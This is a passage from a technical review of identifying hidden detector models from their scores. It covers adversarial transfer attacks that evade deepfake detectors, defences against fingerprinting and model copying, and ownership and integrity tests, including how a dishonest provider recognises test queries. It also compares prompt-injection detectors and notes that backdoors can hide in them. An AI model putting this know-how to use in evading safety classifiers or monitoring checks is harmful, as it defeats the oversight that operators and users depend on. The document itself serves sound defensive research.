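| Architecture type only (CNN or Transformer) | 3.73 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.12 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Every kind of resemblance helped the attacks. The backbone clearly mattered most for AA, while pretraining and training data both mattered more than the backbone for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone may be sensitive to similar small changes, and that detectors with the same training data may rely on similar clues even if their architectures differ. They didn't measure either effect directly. The large effect of pretraining suggests that a fine-tuned public network keeps many of its original weaknesses.

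For an attack like CW-EOT, learning which images a detector was trained on would therefore be at least as useful as learning the name of its backbone. The outsider in the earlier made-up example could learn this about service R. Knowing only that a detector is a CNN helps little with either attack.

Without such knowledge, a single surrogate usually does badly. Averaged over all possible surrogates, 7.21% of fakes transferred under AA and 19.52% under CW-EOT. Only 540 of the 3,540 pairs share a backbone. Together with the 22-point difference, these figures suggest that transfer under AA is roughly 26% when the surrogate has the right backbone and 4% when it doesn't.

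No broad group of detectors was a reliably better source of attacks. For instance, attacks built on Transformers did not transfer significantly better to CNNs than attacks built on CNNs did to Transformers. An attacker with one surrogate therefore can't make up for not knowing the target by choosing a stronger type of network.

The detectors' performance was also fairly modest, with an average AUC of 0.93 on the kind of fake they were trained on but 0.75 on a mixture of all kinds. Each combination of backbone, pretraining and data was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

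### Why an unknown architecture is still weak protection

The same experiment also shows that an operator can't rely much on those low averages. Mamede and colleagues calculated what would happen if an attacker could use the most successful surrogate for each image. They did this once with all 59 other detectors as surrogates, and once excluding any that shared the target's backbone or its complete set of training fakes.

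| Surrogates | AA | CW-EOT | Best of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbitrary surrogate, on average | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best for each image, strict rule | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best for each image, any surrogate | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

Even without a close imitation of the target, at least one surrogate succeeded for 64.48% of the fakes. This is an upper bound, because it selects the best result for each image after the fact. The strict rule leaves 30 surrogates for most targets and 40 for those trained on all kinds of fakes. With two attacks per surrogate, each fake has 60 or 80 altered versions, and the fake counts as a success if any version gets through. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of getting through, at least one would do so 70% of the time.

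An attacker who gets no feedback doesn't know which version to use and can't expect to get near 64%. One who can submit several versions and see the verdicts can get closer by trial and error, but this takes more queries. Mamede and colleagues therefore conclude that keeping the model and its data secret is not enough protection against attackers who can probe the detector.

The strict rule also allows surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, which was the most helpful similarity under CW-EOT. The surrogates and target may share some training fakes, and all 60 detectors learned from the same real images. The 64.48% therefore applies to an attacker who has guessed part of the target's training setup. Such a guess may not be hard, since many developers start from the same few public networks.

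These results are consistent with the low averages. A single attempt is more likely to work when the surrogate resembles the detector, but trying many different surrogates can partly make up for a lack of resemblance. Under the best conditions for the attacker, about 36% of the fakes resisted every surrogate allowed by the strict rule, compared with 4% when close relatives of the detector were available. Keeping both the backbone and the training set from an attacker offers some protection, though part of the gap arises because the strict rule leaves fewer surrogates to choose from.

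### Transfer between families of image detectors

The RAID benchmark of Eddoubi and colleagues gives similar results for detectors of AI-generated images. Its percentages can't be compared with those above, because they measure the share of a detector's AUC that the attack removes, and the attack alters real images as well as fakes. A loss of about 50% reduces a nearly perfect detector to chance, and a loss of 100% means that it ranks every real image as more fake than every fake.

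Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Two others are closely related CNNs based on ResNet-50. The table shows how much AUC each group lost at medium attack strength.

| Surrogate | Loss for CLIP detectors | Loss for the two ResNet-50 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| A different CLIP detector | 78% to 95% | 4% to 6% |
| A different ResNet-50 detector | 2% to 41% | 93% to 99% |
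| All six other detectors together | 87% to 98% | 74% to 87% |

When an attack used a single surrogate, its success depended largely on whether the surrogate came from the same family as the target. Every surrogate left at least one detector almost unaffected. Even a surrogate from the same family could fail. Attacks that used either ResNet-50 detector as the surrogate removed 66% to 91% of the AUC of a third CNN, based on ConvNeXt, but attacks that used the ConvNeXt detector as the surrogate removed less than 8% of the AUC of either ResNet-50 detector.

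This is compatible with the small effect that Mamede and colleagues found for sharing only an architecture type, because detectors in a RAID family share much more than that. The CLIP detectors have the same kind of pretraining, and the two ResNet-50 detectors were retrained on the same images. The experiment can't separate these influences as cleanly as the one with 60 detectors. But it suggests that the training images were not the main reason for the high transfer, because one CLIP detector had also been retrained on them, and attacks built on the ResNet-50 surrogates lowered its AUC by no more than 10%.

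Using all the other detectors together as surrogates worked without knowing the target's family. It cut the AUC of the seven detectors by 55% to 98%, though most of them had close relatives among the surrogates. Of nine detectors that had played no part in the attack, seven lost 13% to 28% of their AUC, and the other two lost 63% and 81%. Being different from the surrogates partly protected most of these nine. An operator gets that protection from having an unusual model, whether or not its design is secret.

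Eddoubi and colleagues also tested the altered images on two commercial detectors, without tailoring them to either one. Sightengine's detector caught 33 of 50 unaltered fakes but none of the altered versions, while Hive's count fell from 30 to 22. Hive's detection rate dropped less even though its model card named a backbone, but the card may not describe the version tested. With only 50 fakes, this comparison is only a hint, but the attack didn't need to identify Sightengine's architecture first.

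### When a name gives away most of the network

Mamede and colleagues trained every layer of their detectors, so even a surrogate with the right backbone and pretraining had different weights from its target. If a developer instead freezes a public backbone, anyone who identifies it can download all of the detector except its small output stage.

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on three detectors of generated images, with the attacker knowing the backbone and its weights but not the output stage. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which the attack succeeded.

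| Backbone | Attacker knows only the backbone | Attacker has full access |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| Swin | 99% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 56% | 62% |

Keeping the output stage secret gave almost no protection. The choice of attack still mattered, since two simpler attacks with the same information succeeded only 28% to 84% of the time. These figures come from a setting that favoured the attacker, who used the same training data as the detector's developer. Musso and colleagues report that success often remained high when the training data were completely different.

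The DINOv2 result supports Kerckhoffs's principle. The attack succeeded less often against the DINOv2 detector with everything disclosed than against the CLIP detector with its output stage hidden. The DINOv2 detector was also reasonably accurate on unaltered images, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for CLIP and 0.79 for Swin. The choice of backbone mattered much more than keeping the rest of the design secret. A different attack might do better against DINOv2, so the 62% success rate doesn't establish how safe it is. But an operator can discover such differences only by testing the detector as if the attacker already knew its design.

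### From identification to evasion

None of these studies began by identifying the target model from its scores. Mamede and colleagues knew which detectors shared a backbone because they had built them, Musso and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the backbone, and Eddoubi and colleagues grouped their results by known architectures. Nobody seems to have tested the whole attack on a detector, from collecting scores to identifying the model to evading the detector.

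A rough calculation shows what the chain might achieve. Suppose an outsider names the right backbone with probability $p$ and then uses a single surrogate with the named backbone. Using the estimates of 26% and 4% for AA, the expected transfer is

$$0.26\,p+0.04\,(1-p).$$

An attacker who guessed among six backbones would fool the detector on about 8% of single attempts. The rate would rise to 15% with a method that identifies the backbone correctly half the time, and to 24% with one that is right 90% of the time. With CW-EOT, the rates would be about 20% for guessing and 30% for the 90% method. Most single attempts would therefore fail even with excellent identification if the developer had fine-tuned the whole network. These estimates assume that detectors with easily identified backbones are as easy to fool as others, which may be wrong.

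Experiments with ImageNet classifiers come closer to the full chain. Oh and colleagues' attack became only slightly more effective when they first predicted the hidden classifier's family. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, found that the choice of surrogate mattered much more. They scored surrogates by how much an attacker had to change an image, where 1 means the surrogate was as good as full access to the target and 0 means it was no better than an attack that only queried the target.

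Across 48 classifiers, the average surrogate scored below 0, so an attacker who picked one at random would usually have done better without it. The best single surrogate scored between 0 and 0.5. These averages exclude surrogates with an architecture similar to the target's, which usually transferred better. But EfficientNet-B0, for example, was a better surrogate for the large version of MixNet than the medium version was. The best surrogate also varied from image to image.

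Maho and colleagues choose a surrogate without having to identify the target. They send the target a few preliminary queries and estimate how similar it is to each candidate, much as in the nearest-match search. They combine this estimate with a second measure that depends on the image, and report that the method is very good at finding the best surrogate.

An auditor who accuses a company of running somebody else's model needs a high similarity, a clear margin and a low rate of false matches. An attacker can use the closest candidate even when the correct answer is "none of these", and a wrong choice only means a failed attempt. An identification method that is too unreliable to support an accusation could still help an attacker evade the detector.

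Identifying a detector's model from its scores would help an attacker only if detectors that score ordinary images similarly also tend to be fooled by the same altered images. Mamede and colleagues have published the transfer results for all their pairs of detectors. Anyone who also had the 60 detectors' scores on unaltered images could calculate the class-centred similarity of each pair and check whether it predicts transfer.

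## How an operator can hide the model, and what it costs

An operator who runs a known detector, or a modified version of one, can make it harder to identify by returning less precise scores, changing the model or restricting queries. Most of these measures also make the service worse for honest customers. Nobody seems to have tested how well they hide a detector, so the evidence comes from simple calculations and from experiments on other models and attacks.

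### Rounding the scores

A score rounded to one decimal place can take only 11 values. If they were all equally likely, each query would provide $\log_2 11 \approx 3.46$ bits, compared with 6.66 bits for the 101 values of a score with two decimals. Real detectors provide less, because they score many images close to 0 or 1.

The effect of rounding on the score vector depends on how widely the scores vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class, rounding to one decimal adds an error of about 0.03, and the class-centred scores still correlate at about 0.99 with the unrounded ones. But if a detector scores nearly every fake between 0.96 and 1.00, all of those scores become 1.0 and the differences between them disappear.

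Sending more images helps the outsider, as does rounding the candidates' scores the way the operator does before comparing them. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the rounded score stays the same, but the outsider could send slightly altered versions of an image. If the image's unrounded score is close to 0.85, some versions will return 0.8 and others 0.9, and the proportions show roughly what the unrounded score is.

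*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and colleagues, measured how rounding a model's scores affects attempts to copy it. Their attack used class probabilities to solve equations for the weights of simple classifiers. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. Labels alone were enough for a nearly perfect copy, but took about 100 times as many queries. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) reports that rounding had no effect on a different copying attack, which, like nearest-match identification, doesn't need exact scores.

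Honest customers lose control over the threshold. Someone who wants to review only the most suspicious 1% of images may find that 20% of all images share a score of 1.0. In the extreme case, the service returns only a label, which makes identification harder but not always impossible, as the experiments with metamodels and guardrails showed. Some companies have accepted a similar loss. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that several major language model providers removed or restricted a feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the models' complete scores.

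### Recalibrating the scores

A recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can mislead an outsider who uses cosine similarity, but not one who uses Spearman correlation. If the operator of U, the service in the six-image example, raised every score to the fourth power, the class-centred cosine between the old and new scores would be 0.82, but the Spearman correlation would still be 1.

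Customers who need only a yes-or-no answer get the same answers as before, as long as the operator tells them the threshold has moved from 0.5 to 0.0625. But the new scores no longer work as probabilities. For example, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.41.

Recalibration hides more when the scores are also rounded, because it can move different scores close enough together to round to the same value. Rounded to one decimal, U's recalibrated scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.0 for the fakes and 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0 for the real images. The fake that originally scored 0.40 now ties with the real images that scored 0.10 and 0.05. This removes information an outsider could have used, but it also lowers the AUC from 0.889 to 0.778.

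### Adding noise

Suppose that a candidate is exactly the hidden model, so their class-centred scores have a correlation of 1. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of those scores, and suppose the operator adds independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The covariance is still $\sigma^2$, but the noisy scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, so the correlation becomes

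$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$, this is $0.2/\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.89. The formula doesn't account for the limits of 0 and 1 on scores, which would distort the noise near both ends.

The noise shrinks the correlation with every other candidate by the same factor, so the right candidate still ranks first on a large probe set. But telling close candidates apart takes more images. Correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, for example, would become 0.76 and 0.73, and by the rough standard-error formula used earlier, separating them with the same confidence would take about 2.7 times as many.

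The operator would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.27 to push a perfect match below a threshold of 0.60, which is more than the standard deviation of the scores themselves. With that much noise, an image that should score 0.60 would fall below 0.5 about 35% of the time, compared with 16% for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

An outsider can average out the noise by sending each image several times, but only if the service draws fresh noise for every query. The operator can prevent this by calculating the noise from the file, so the same file always gets the same noise. The table gives the correlation with the right candidate in the example.

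| Times each image is sent | Fresh noise | Noise fixed for each file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of noise against copying. Its defence, also called Caliber, adds noise to a model's raw outputs, but only for accounts that the operator suspects. In one experiment, the noise lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 64% to about 47%. A copy trained on one noisy answer per image was 50.0% accurate, compared with 60.5% for a copy trained without noise. Averaging 16 answers per image raised the copy's accuracy to 60.4% when the noise was redrawn for each query, but the copy was only 50.3% accurate when the noise was fixed for each image.

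Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can average out fixed noise by sending many slightly different versions of an image, because each version gets its own noise. Someone using this method to identify a detector would have to run the candidate models on the same altered versions, since even re-saving an image can change its score.

Noise strong enough to hinder identification also degrades the results of an honest customer whom the operator suspects by mistake. In a test on 100 image classes, Caliber's noise changed 42.6% of the labels. Among the fifth of images with the least certain predictions, it changed 72.8%. Borderline images are often the most useful for identifying the model, but they are also the ones for which a customer most needs a reliable answer.

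Some noise arises without any effort by the operator. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that ordinary differences in how providers run language models change the outputs enough to defeat some fingerprinting methods. Unrecorded resizing and cropping could similarly affect a detector's scores.

### Averaging several detectors

An operator can also run two detectors and report their average score. Suppose their class-centred scores are uncorrelated and both have variance $\sigma^2$. The average then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt2$ and a covariance of $\sigma^2/2$ with each detector, so its correlation with each is

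$$r=\frac{\sigma^2/2}{\sigma\cdot\sigma/\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71.$$

If an operator averages the scores of $k$ uncorrelated detectors with equal variance, the average has a correlation of $1/\sqrt k$ with each detector. Averaging four would lower the correlation to 0.50, below the example threshold of 0.60. Averaging is less effective with real detectors, because their scores are correlated when some of the same images are hard to classify. If every pair of detectors has a correlation of 0.3, the average of two has a correlation of 0.81 with each, and the average of four has a correlation of 0.69 with each.

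If an operator returns the average of two detectors' scores, repeated queries can't separate them, because the average is the same every time. But an outsider who suspects an average can calculate the average for each pair of known candidates without sending more queries. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and if the right pair is among them, its average will match the returned scores almost perfectly. With so many comparisons, the threshold for accepting a match has to be higher. If one of the two detectors is private, the outsider can at best identify the other.

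The main drawback is the extra computing, since the operator has to run every detector on every image. Customers may benefit, because averaging can raise the AUC, as it did in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that combining models would also make copying harder, but they didn't test this.

A service could choose one of its models at random for each query instead of averaging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this as a way for a dishonest provider to hide that it sometimes substitutes a cheaper language model. If a detector did this, an outsider could discover it by sending the same image several times and getting different scores.

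### Changing the model within an accuracy budget

In the threat model of Maho and colleagues, the operator wants to keep the model anonymous but can't afford to ruin it. The operator may replace an original model $m$ with a variant $v$ only if

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}(m)-\mathrm{acc}(v)}{\mathrm{acc}(m)}<0.15.$$

The 15% limit is relative to the original's accuracy, so a detector that is 90% accurate could fall to just above 76.5%, more than doubling its error rate. Few customers would accept that, so the limit is generous to the operator.

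The threat model also assumes that the operator lacks the data, expertise or computing power to train an accurate model from scratch, or to retrain an existing one more than lightly. An operator without these limits could build a model unrelated to any in the database. The assumption is reasonable for a company that resells somebody else's public detector, but less so for a vendor with its own large collection of fakes.

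Within these limits, the method should in principle work after any change that leaves the variant's answers statistically dependent on the original's. Maho and colleagues treat a modification as a noisy communication line that takes in the original's answers and puts out the variant's. Compression, pruning and light fine-tuning all introduce errors, but more queries make any remaining dependence easier to detect.

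Losing accuracy makes a variant look less like its original. Suppose a classifier falls from 80% to 68% accuracy, the largest drop the budget allows. Even if it repeats all of the original's mistakes, its additional mistakes raise the distance based on mutual information to at least 0.42 out of 1. The variant may still be much closer to its original than to any other model.

Maho and colleagues created nearly 1,200 variants and discarded more than 100 for losing too much accuracy. JPEG compression was the safest change, since all 35 classifiers stayed within the allowed accuracy loss at every quality level tested, but it did little to hide them. Equalizing the contrast of each image pushed eight of the 35 past that limit, and removing even 1% of all weights did the same to two classifiers.

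Randomized smoothing is the hardest change to recognise, but it takes roughly 100 times as much computing because the model must process 100 noisy copies of every image.

### Limiting queries

Comparing score vectors might take 100 to 500 queries, and many honest customers would send at least that many. A query limit low enough to prevent identification would therefore make the service useless for a newsroom or a social media company.

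Query limits are more useful when combined with noise. Sending 200 images 16 times each to average out the noise takes 3,200 queries, which an operator can notice or forbid more easily than 200. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend combining Caliber with query limits.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) mentions another approach, in which the customer must do extra computing for each query but still gets an exact answer. Copying a model could then take a lot of computing, since it may require thousands of queries, but the extra work would probably not deter someone who needs only a few hundred.

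An outsider can also get around a limit by using several accounts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* advises people who fingerprint a service to vary their accounts, locations and usage patterns so that the provider can't recognise them. A provider that recognises published test inputs could answer them with a different model, so the paper recommends keeping some of the inputs private and replacing them over time.

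### Defences tested against copying

Published experiments have tested two other defences, but against attackers trying to copy an image classifier, not outsiders trying to identify a detector. Copying takes many more useful answers than identification, so a defence that works against one may fail against the other.

In *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)*, Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023) studied a service that holds several models. The customer specifies a minimum accuracy and a maximum response time, and the service picks a model that meets both. An attacker who wants to copy one particular model first has to find limits that always select it. A simple search found the right limits for all 12 models in 411 queries. Sanyal and colleagues call this step "fingerprinting", although it doesn't compare scores.

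The defence adds noise to the requested accuracy and response time, so the attacker's queries often reach the wrong model. The scores stay exact. The table shows the results for copying a medium-sized model with 4,000 queries.

| Attack and defence | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no defence | 87.5% | 78.0% |
| Search, moderate noise | 85.1% | 77.0% |
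| Search, strongest noise | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| No search, no defence | 73.0% | 70.3% |

The strongest noise caused the largest reductions, 9.8 points in the copy's accuracy and 4.8 in agreement. But adding noise means that honest customers don't always get the accuracy and speed they asked for. Sanyal and colleagues prefer the moderate setting, which met both requirements for more than 80% of queries but reduced the copy's accuracy by only 2.5 points. For the largest model, even the strongest noise made a difference of just 0.5 points. The defence also can't help a service that runs a single detector, because there is no other model to send queries to.

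*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes D-ADD, a defence that returns random labels only to suspicious accounts. It compares the model's internal features for an account's recent images, usually the last 64, with those for the training images, and treats the account as suspicious if they differ too much.

This reduced the accuracy of copies of a ten-class classifier from 87–91% to 10–11%, which is close to guessing. Across five classifiers, the protected model lost at most 0.09 points of accuracy on ordinary test images.

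D-ADD relies on honest customers' images resembling the training data more than an attacker's do. Someone who wants to identify a detector can send ordinary photographs and fakes, as customers do, so D-ADD might not flag them. It could also flag honest customers who check images from a new generator. Mei and colleagues tested honest images from a different source than the training data, with a threshold that let 95% of them through. The same threshold let through 1% to 2% of the malicious queries for one classifier and 8% to 14% for another. The other 5% of honest queries would have received random labels, and with a two-class detector half of those labels would be wrong.

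An outsider whom D-ADD flagged would see little correlation with any candidate and might wrongly conclude that the model was missing from the database. Adding a few very easy images to the probe set would expose the problem, because the service would get about half of them wrong.

*Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) tests a defence against identification, but for language models. A second language model rewords each answer before the user sees it. This reduced the success rate of the identification method LLMmap from 90–100% to 5–45%, depending on the model. The reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 for the most effective rewording instructions. An operator has much less freedom to change a detector's score. The nearest equivalent to rewording is an increasing recalibration,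 which doesn't hide the model from an outsider who compares ranks.

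## Checking ownership, duplication and secrecy with the same method

Customers, model owners and operators also have reasons to compare models' answers, and they can use the same method as attackers for their own checks.

### Two detectors with identical scores

A prompt injection is text someone plants in an email or web page to make an AI agent follow instructions its user never gave. Prompt-injection detectors are small classifiers that screen text before the agent reads it. Liu (2026) evaluated 15 of them in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Another detector, Injec-Guard, returned the same scores as PIGuard on every input Liu scored, so the results list the pair once.

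According to the model card, Hugging Face's *PIGuard*, the developers renamed InjecGuard to PIGuard because of licensing issues. But Mozilla.ai's *InjecGuard*, the documentation of a software library that supports both, called PIGuard a "drop-in upgrade" that added a new training strategy. The original paper, *InjecGuard* (2024), had already introduced that strategy. The two papers' abstracts also report different improvements over the best earlier model, 30.8% in *InjecGuard* and 30.4% in *PIGuard* (Li and colleagues, 2025). Someone who read only the library documentation and the abstracts could easily have concluded that PIGuard was a newer, different model. A later version of the documentation, *PIGuard*, no longer calls it an upgrade and gives licensing as the reason for the new name.

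Liu's evaluation sets contain about 16,000 texts, counting repeats. If two models give equal scores to 10,000 random texts, we can be 95% confident that they differ on at most about 0.03% of similar texts. Retraining a network would normally change most of its scores at least slightly, so the two detectors are almost certainly the same model on ordinary text.

Two detectors with identical scores may still differ. One could contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes it pass any text, and ordinary inputs would never trigger it. The files may also differ. Hugging Face lists 738 MB of weights for *PIGuard* and 735 MB for *InjecGuard*. The extra 3 MB might be weights that don't affect the scores, but the scores alone can't confirm this. They also can't show which model came first or whether anyone had permission to copy it.

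Anyone who runs both detectors in the hope that one will catch what the other misses would double the computing and catch nothing extra.

Sharing a backbone doesn't make detectors nearly so alike. Five detectors in the study are classifiers built on DeBERTa-v3, a public language model, and each has 184 million weights. The table shows how often each one flagged harmless text from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated tasks for agents. The last column shows how many injections each one caught on a third test, BIPIA, at a threshold that flagged 1% of BIPIA's harmless texts.

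| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo texts flagged | Harmless τ-bench texts flagged | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 1.8% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 4.9% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 are different detectors, because their error rates differ in the last two columns even though they are similar in the first. PIGuard does better on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. These are error rates rather than similarities between score vectors, but they suggest that training data can matter more than the backbone.

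Input processing affects text detectors as well as image detectors. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's texts, PIGuard's false-alarm rate on one set fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

### Looking for stolen copies

Liu could download both models, but an owner looking for a stolen copy usually has to rely on queries. IPGuard, which first appeared in 2019, is one of the best-known tests for this. Its strengths and weaknesses both come from its design, which uses the altered images that earlier sections compared with ordinary ones.

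Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, start with an image that the owner's classifier assigns to class $i$ and choose another class $j$. If $Z_c$ is the classifier's raw output for class $c$, they alter the image to minimize

$$\max(0,\,Z_i-Z_j+k)+\max\!\Big(0,\,\max_{t\ne i,j}Z_t-Z_i\Big).$$

The first term reaches zero once class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second once no other class is ahead of $i$. The result is an image just on the $j$ side of the boundary between the two classes.

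The number $k$ controls how far past the boundary the image goes. If it is too small, light fine-tuning can change the label, so the owner will miss modified copies. If it is too large, unrelated classifiers will also label the image $j$, so the owner will accuse innocent people.

The owner sends 100 such images to the suspect service and counts how many labels match. For each collection of images, the table gives the least similar modified copy and the most similar unrelated classifier.

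| Image collection | Modified copies | Unrelated classifiers | Lowest match among copies | Highest match among unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 80 | 71% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 80 | 99% | 2% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10 | 90% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, any threshold between 9% and 71% would have separated the two groups perfectly. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the unrelated classifiers included 50 with the same architecture and training data as the owner's but different random starting weights. The test rejected those too, so a match depends on the particular weights and not just the design.

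An AUC of 1 would describe all three results equally well, even though the gap is much narrower for CIFAR-10. Cao and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards a wide gap, because the classifiers they tested are only some of those an owner might meet. Let $R(\tau)$ be the share of copies that the test accepts at threshold $\tau$, and $U(\tau)$ the share of unrelated classifiers that it rejects. Their measure is

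$$\mathrm{ARUC}=\int_0^1\min\{R(\tau),U(\tau)\}\,d\tau.$$

It came to 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 1.00 for CIFAR-100 and 0.98 for ImageNet.

With a two-class detector, the second term in the formula disappears. An image altered just enough to change its label from "fake" to "real" will match on an unrelated detector only if the alteration fools that detector too. The transfer experiments of Mamede and colleagues suggest this would be fairly rare for detectors with different backbones, but more common for those that share one.

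### Choosing test inputs with known copies and strangers

Cao and colleagues didn't test copies trained on the original's answers, and they expected thieves to look for modifications that move the boundaries. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested IPGuard on copies that are harder to identify, including new models trained on the original's answers and copies that had undergone adversarial training, in which a developer retrains a network on altered images so that they no longer fool it. IPGuard's AUC for distinguishing 120 copies from 120 independent classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, depending on the protected model.

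Their own method, also called IrisFP, moves each image close to the point where the boundaries between all the classes meet. The classifier then gives one class a slightly higher probability than the others, which are about equally likely. That class leads by more than it would near a single boundary, so the label is less likely to change if somebody modifies the model. The method then makes four slightly different versions of each image, each aimed at a randomly chosen class, so a suspect model has to reproduce a pattern of five labels.

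The next step is the most useful one for other kinds of test. The owner prepares nine modified copies of the protected model and nine independently trained models, then sends every group of five images to all 18. For each group, let $\mu_V$ and $\sigma_V$ be the mean and standard deviation of the match rate among the copies, and $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ the same for the independent models. The method keeps the 40 groups with the largest

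$$d=\frac{\mu_V-\mu_I}{\sqrt{(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_I^2)/2}}.$$

Each group also gets its own threshold, an average of the two means in which the less variable set of models counts for more:

$$\theta=\frac{\mu_V/\sigma_V+\mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_V+1/\sigma_I}.$$

Suppose copies match a group 80% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.20, and independent models match 20% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $d$ is about 3.8 and the threshold is 0.40, so a suspect has to match at least two of a group's five labels to count as matching the group. The final decision depends on how many of the 40 groups the suspect matches.

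With 200 queries, IrisFP had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.96 across 11 protected models. Geng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On CIFAR-10, the initial images alone had an AUC of 0.691, which rose to 0.748 after selection. The complete method reached 0.893, compared with 0.812 when every group had the same threshold. For one protected model, the AUC rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200, and more queries barely raised it further.

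IrisFP still had trouble with adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, its AUC for adversarially trained copies of one model was only 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test may also have been somewhat easier than a real case, because the nine reference copies included three of the six kinds of modification used in the final test.

The selection step doesn't depend on altered images. The owner of a deepfake detector could fine-tune and compress it in several ways, gather some unrelated detectors, and keep the ordinary images that best separate the two groups. A suspicious operator would find it harder to recognise ordinary images as a test than altered ones.

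### Checking that a provider hasn't changed a model

A company that pays a cloud provider to run its model may want to check that the provider hasn't compressed it to save money or added a backdoor. Unlike an ownership test, which needs inputs whose labels stay the same when the model is modified, this integrity test needs inputs whose labels change as soon as anyone tampers with the model. The company records the original model's labels for these inputs in advance and compares them with the service's answers.

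*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya et al., 2026) shows that a provider can recognise such sensitive inputs. A dishonest provider can then answer the test queries with the original model and all other queries with the altered one.

Part of their argument is a short proof. Suppose the provider creates an altered version of the model, runs each query through both versions, and treats it as a test if the labels differ. Let $a$ be the average chance that tampering changes the label of a test input, and $b$ the same for an ordinary input. The provider catches a share $a$ of the tests and correctly passes a share $1-b$ of ordinary queries, so its balanced accuracy is

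$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac{1+(a-b)}{2}.$$

Test inputs are easier to recognise when they are much more sensitive than ordinary ones. For SDBF, the most sensitive of five published integrity tests, $a-b$ averaged 0.42, so the best possible method for recognising its test inputs must have a balanced accuracy of at least 71%.

Hoque and colleagues then built much better recognisers, which are classifiers that use the model's outputs and internal features for a single query. They tested the recognisers on nine pairings of three image networks with three image datasets. When the provider knew which integrity test the owner was using, the average AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000.

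The last column of the table gives the number of queries the owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels, if the provider answers every recognised test with the original model. The averages cover 30 altered versions of each model.

| Test inputs | Labels changed by tampering | Inputs the provider recognised | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 100% | At least 708,000 |
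| IBSF | 45.8% | 99.9% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 1.2% | 221 |

If the provider did not filter queries, SDBF would need about 20 queries on average to produce ten changed labels, compared with 141 for ordinary images. With filtering, ordinary images need far fewer queries than any of the specialised tests.

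A provider that doesn't know the test is worse at recognising its inputs. When Hoque and colleagues left one test out of the recogniser's training data, it caught 98% to 100% of inputs from SDBF, IBSF and SSF, but only 54% from PublicCheck and 66% from MiSentry. In the worst case for the provider, a recogniser trained only on MiSentry caught 25% of PublicCheck's inputs. The owner then needed 66 queries, fewer than with ordinary images.

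The proof explains only part of these results. SSF's inputs were 0.059 more sensitive than ordinary ones. For that difference, the proof guarantees a balanced accuracy of only about 53%, yet the provider recognised nearly all of them. Most of the signal probably came from traces of how the owner made the images. Hoque and colleagues also designed inputs that were harder to recognise, but tampering changed the labels of these inputs only 7.2% of the time, so they were hardly more useful than ordinary images.

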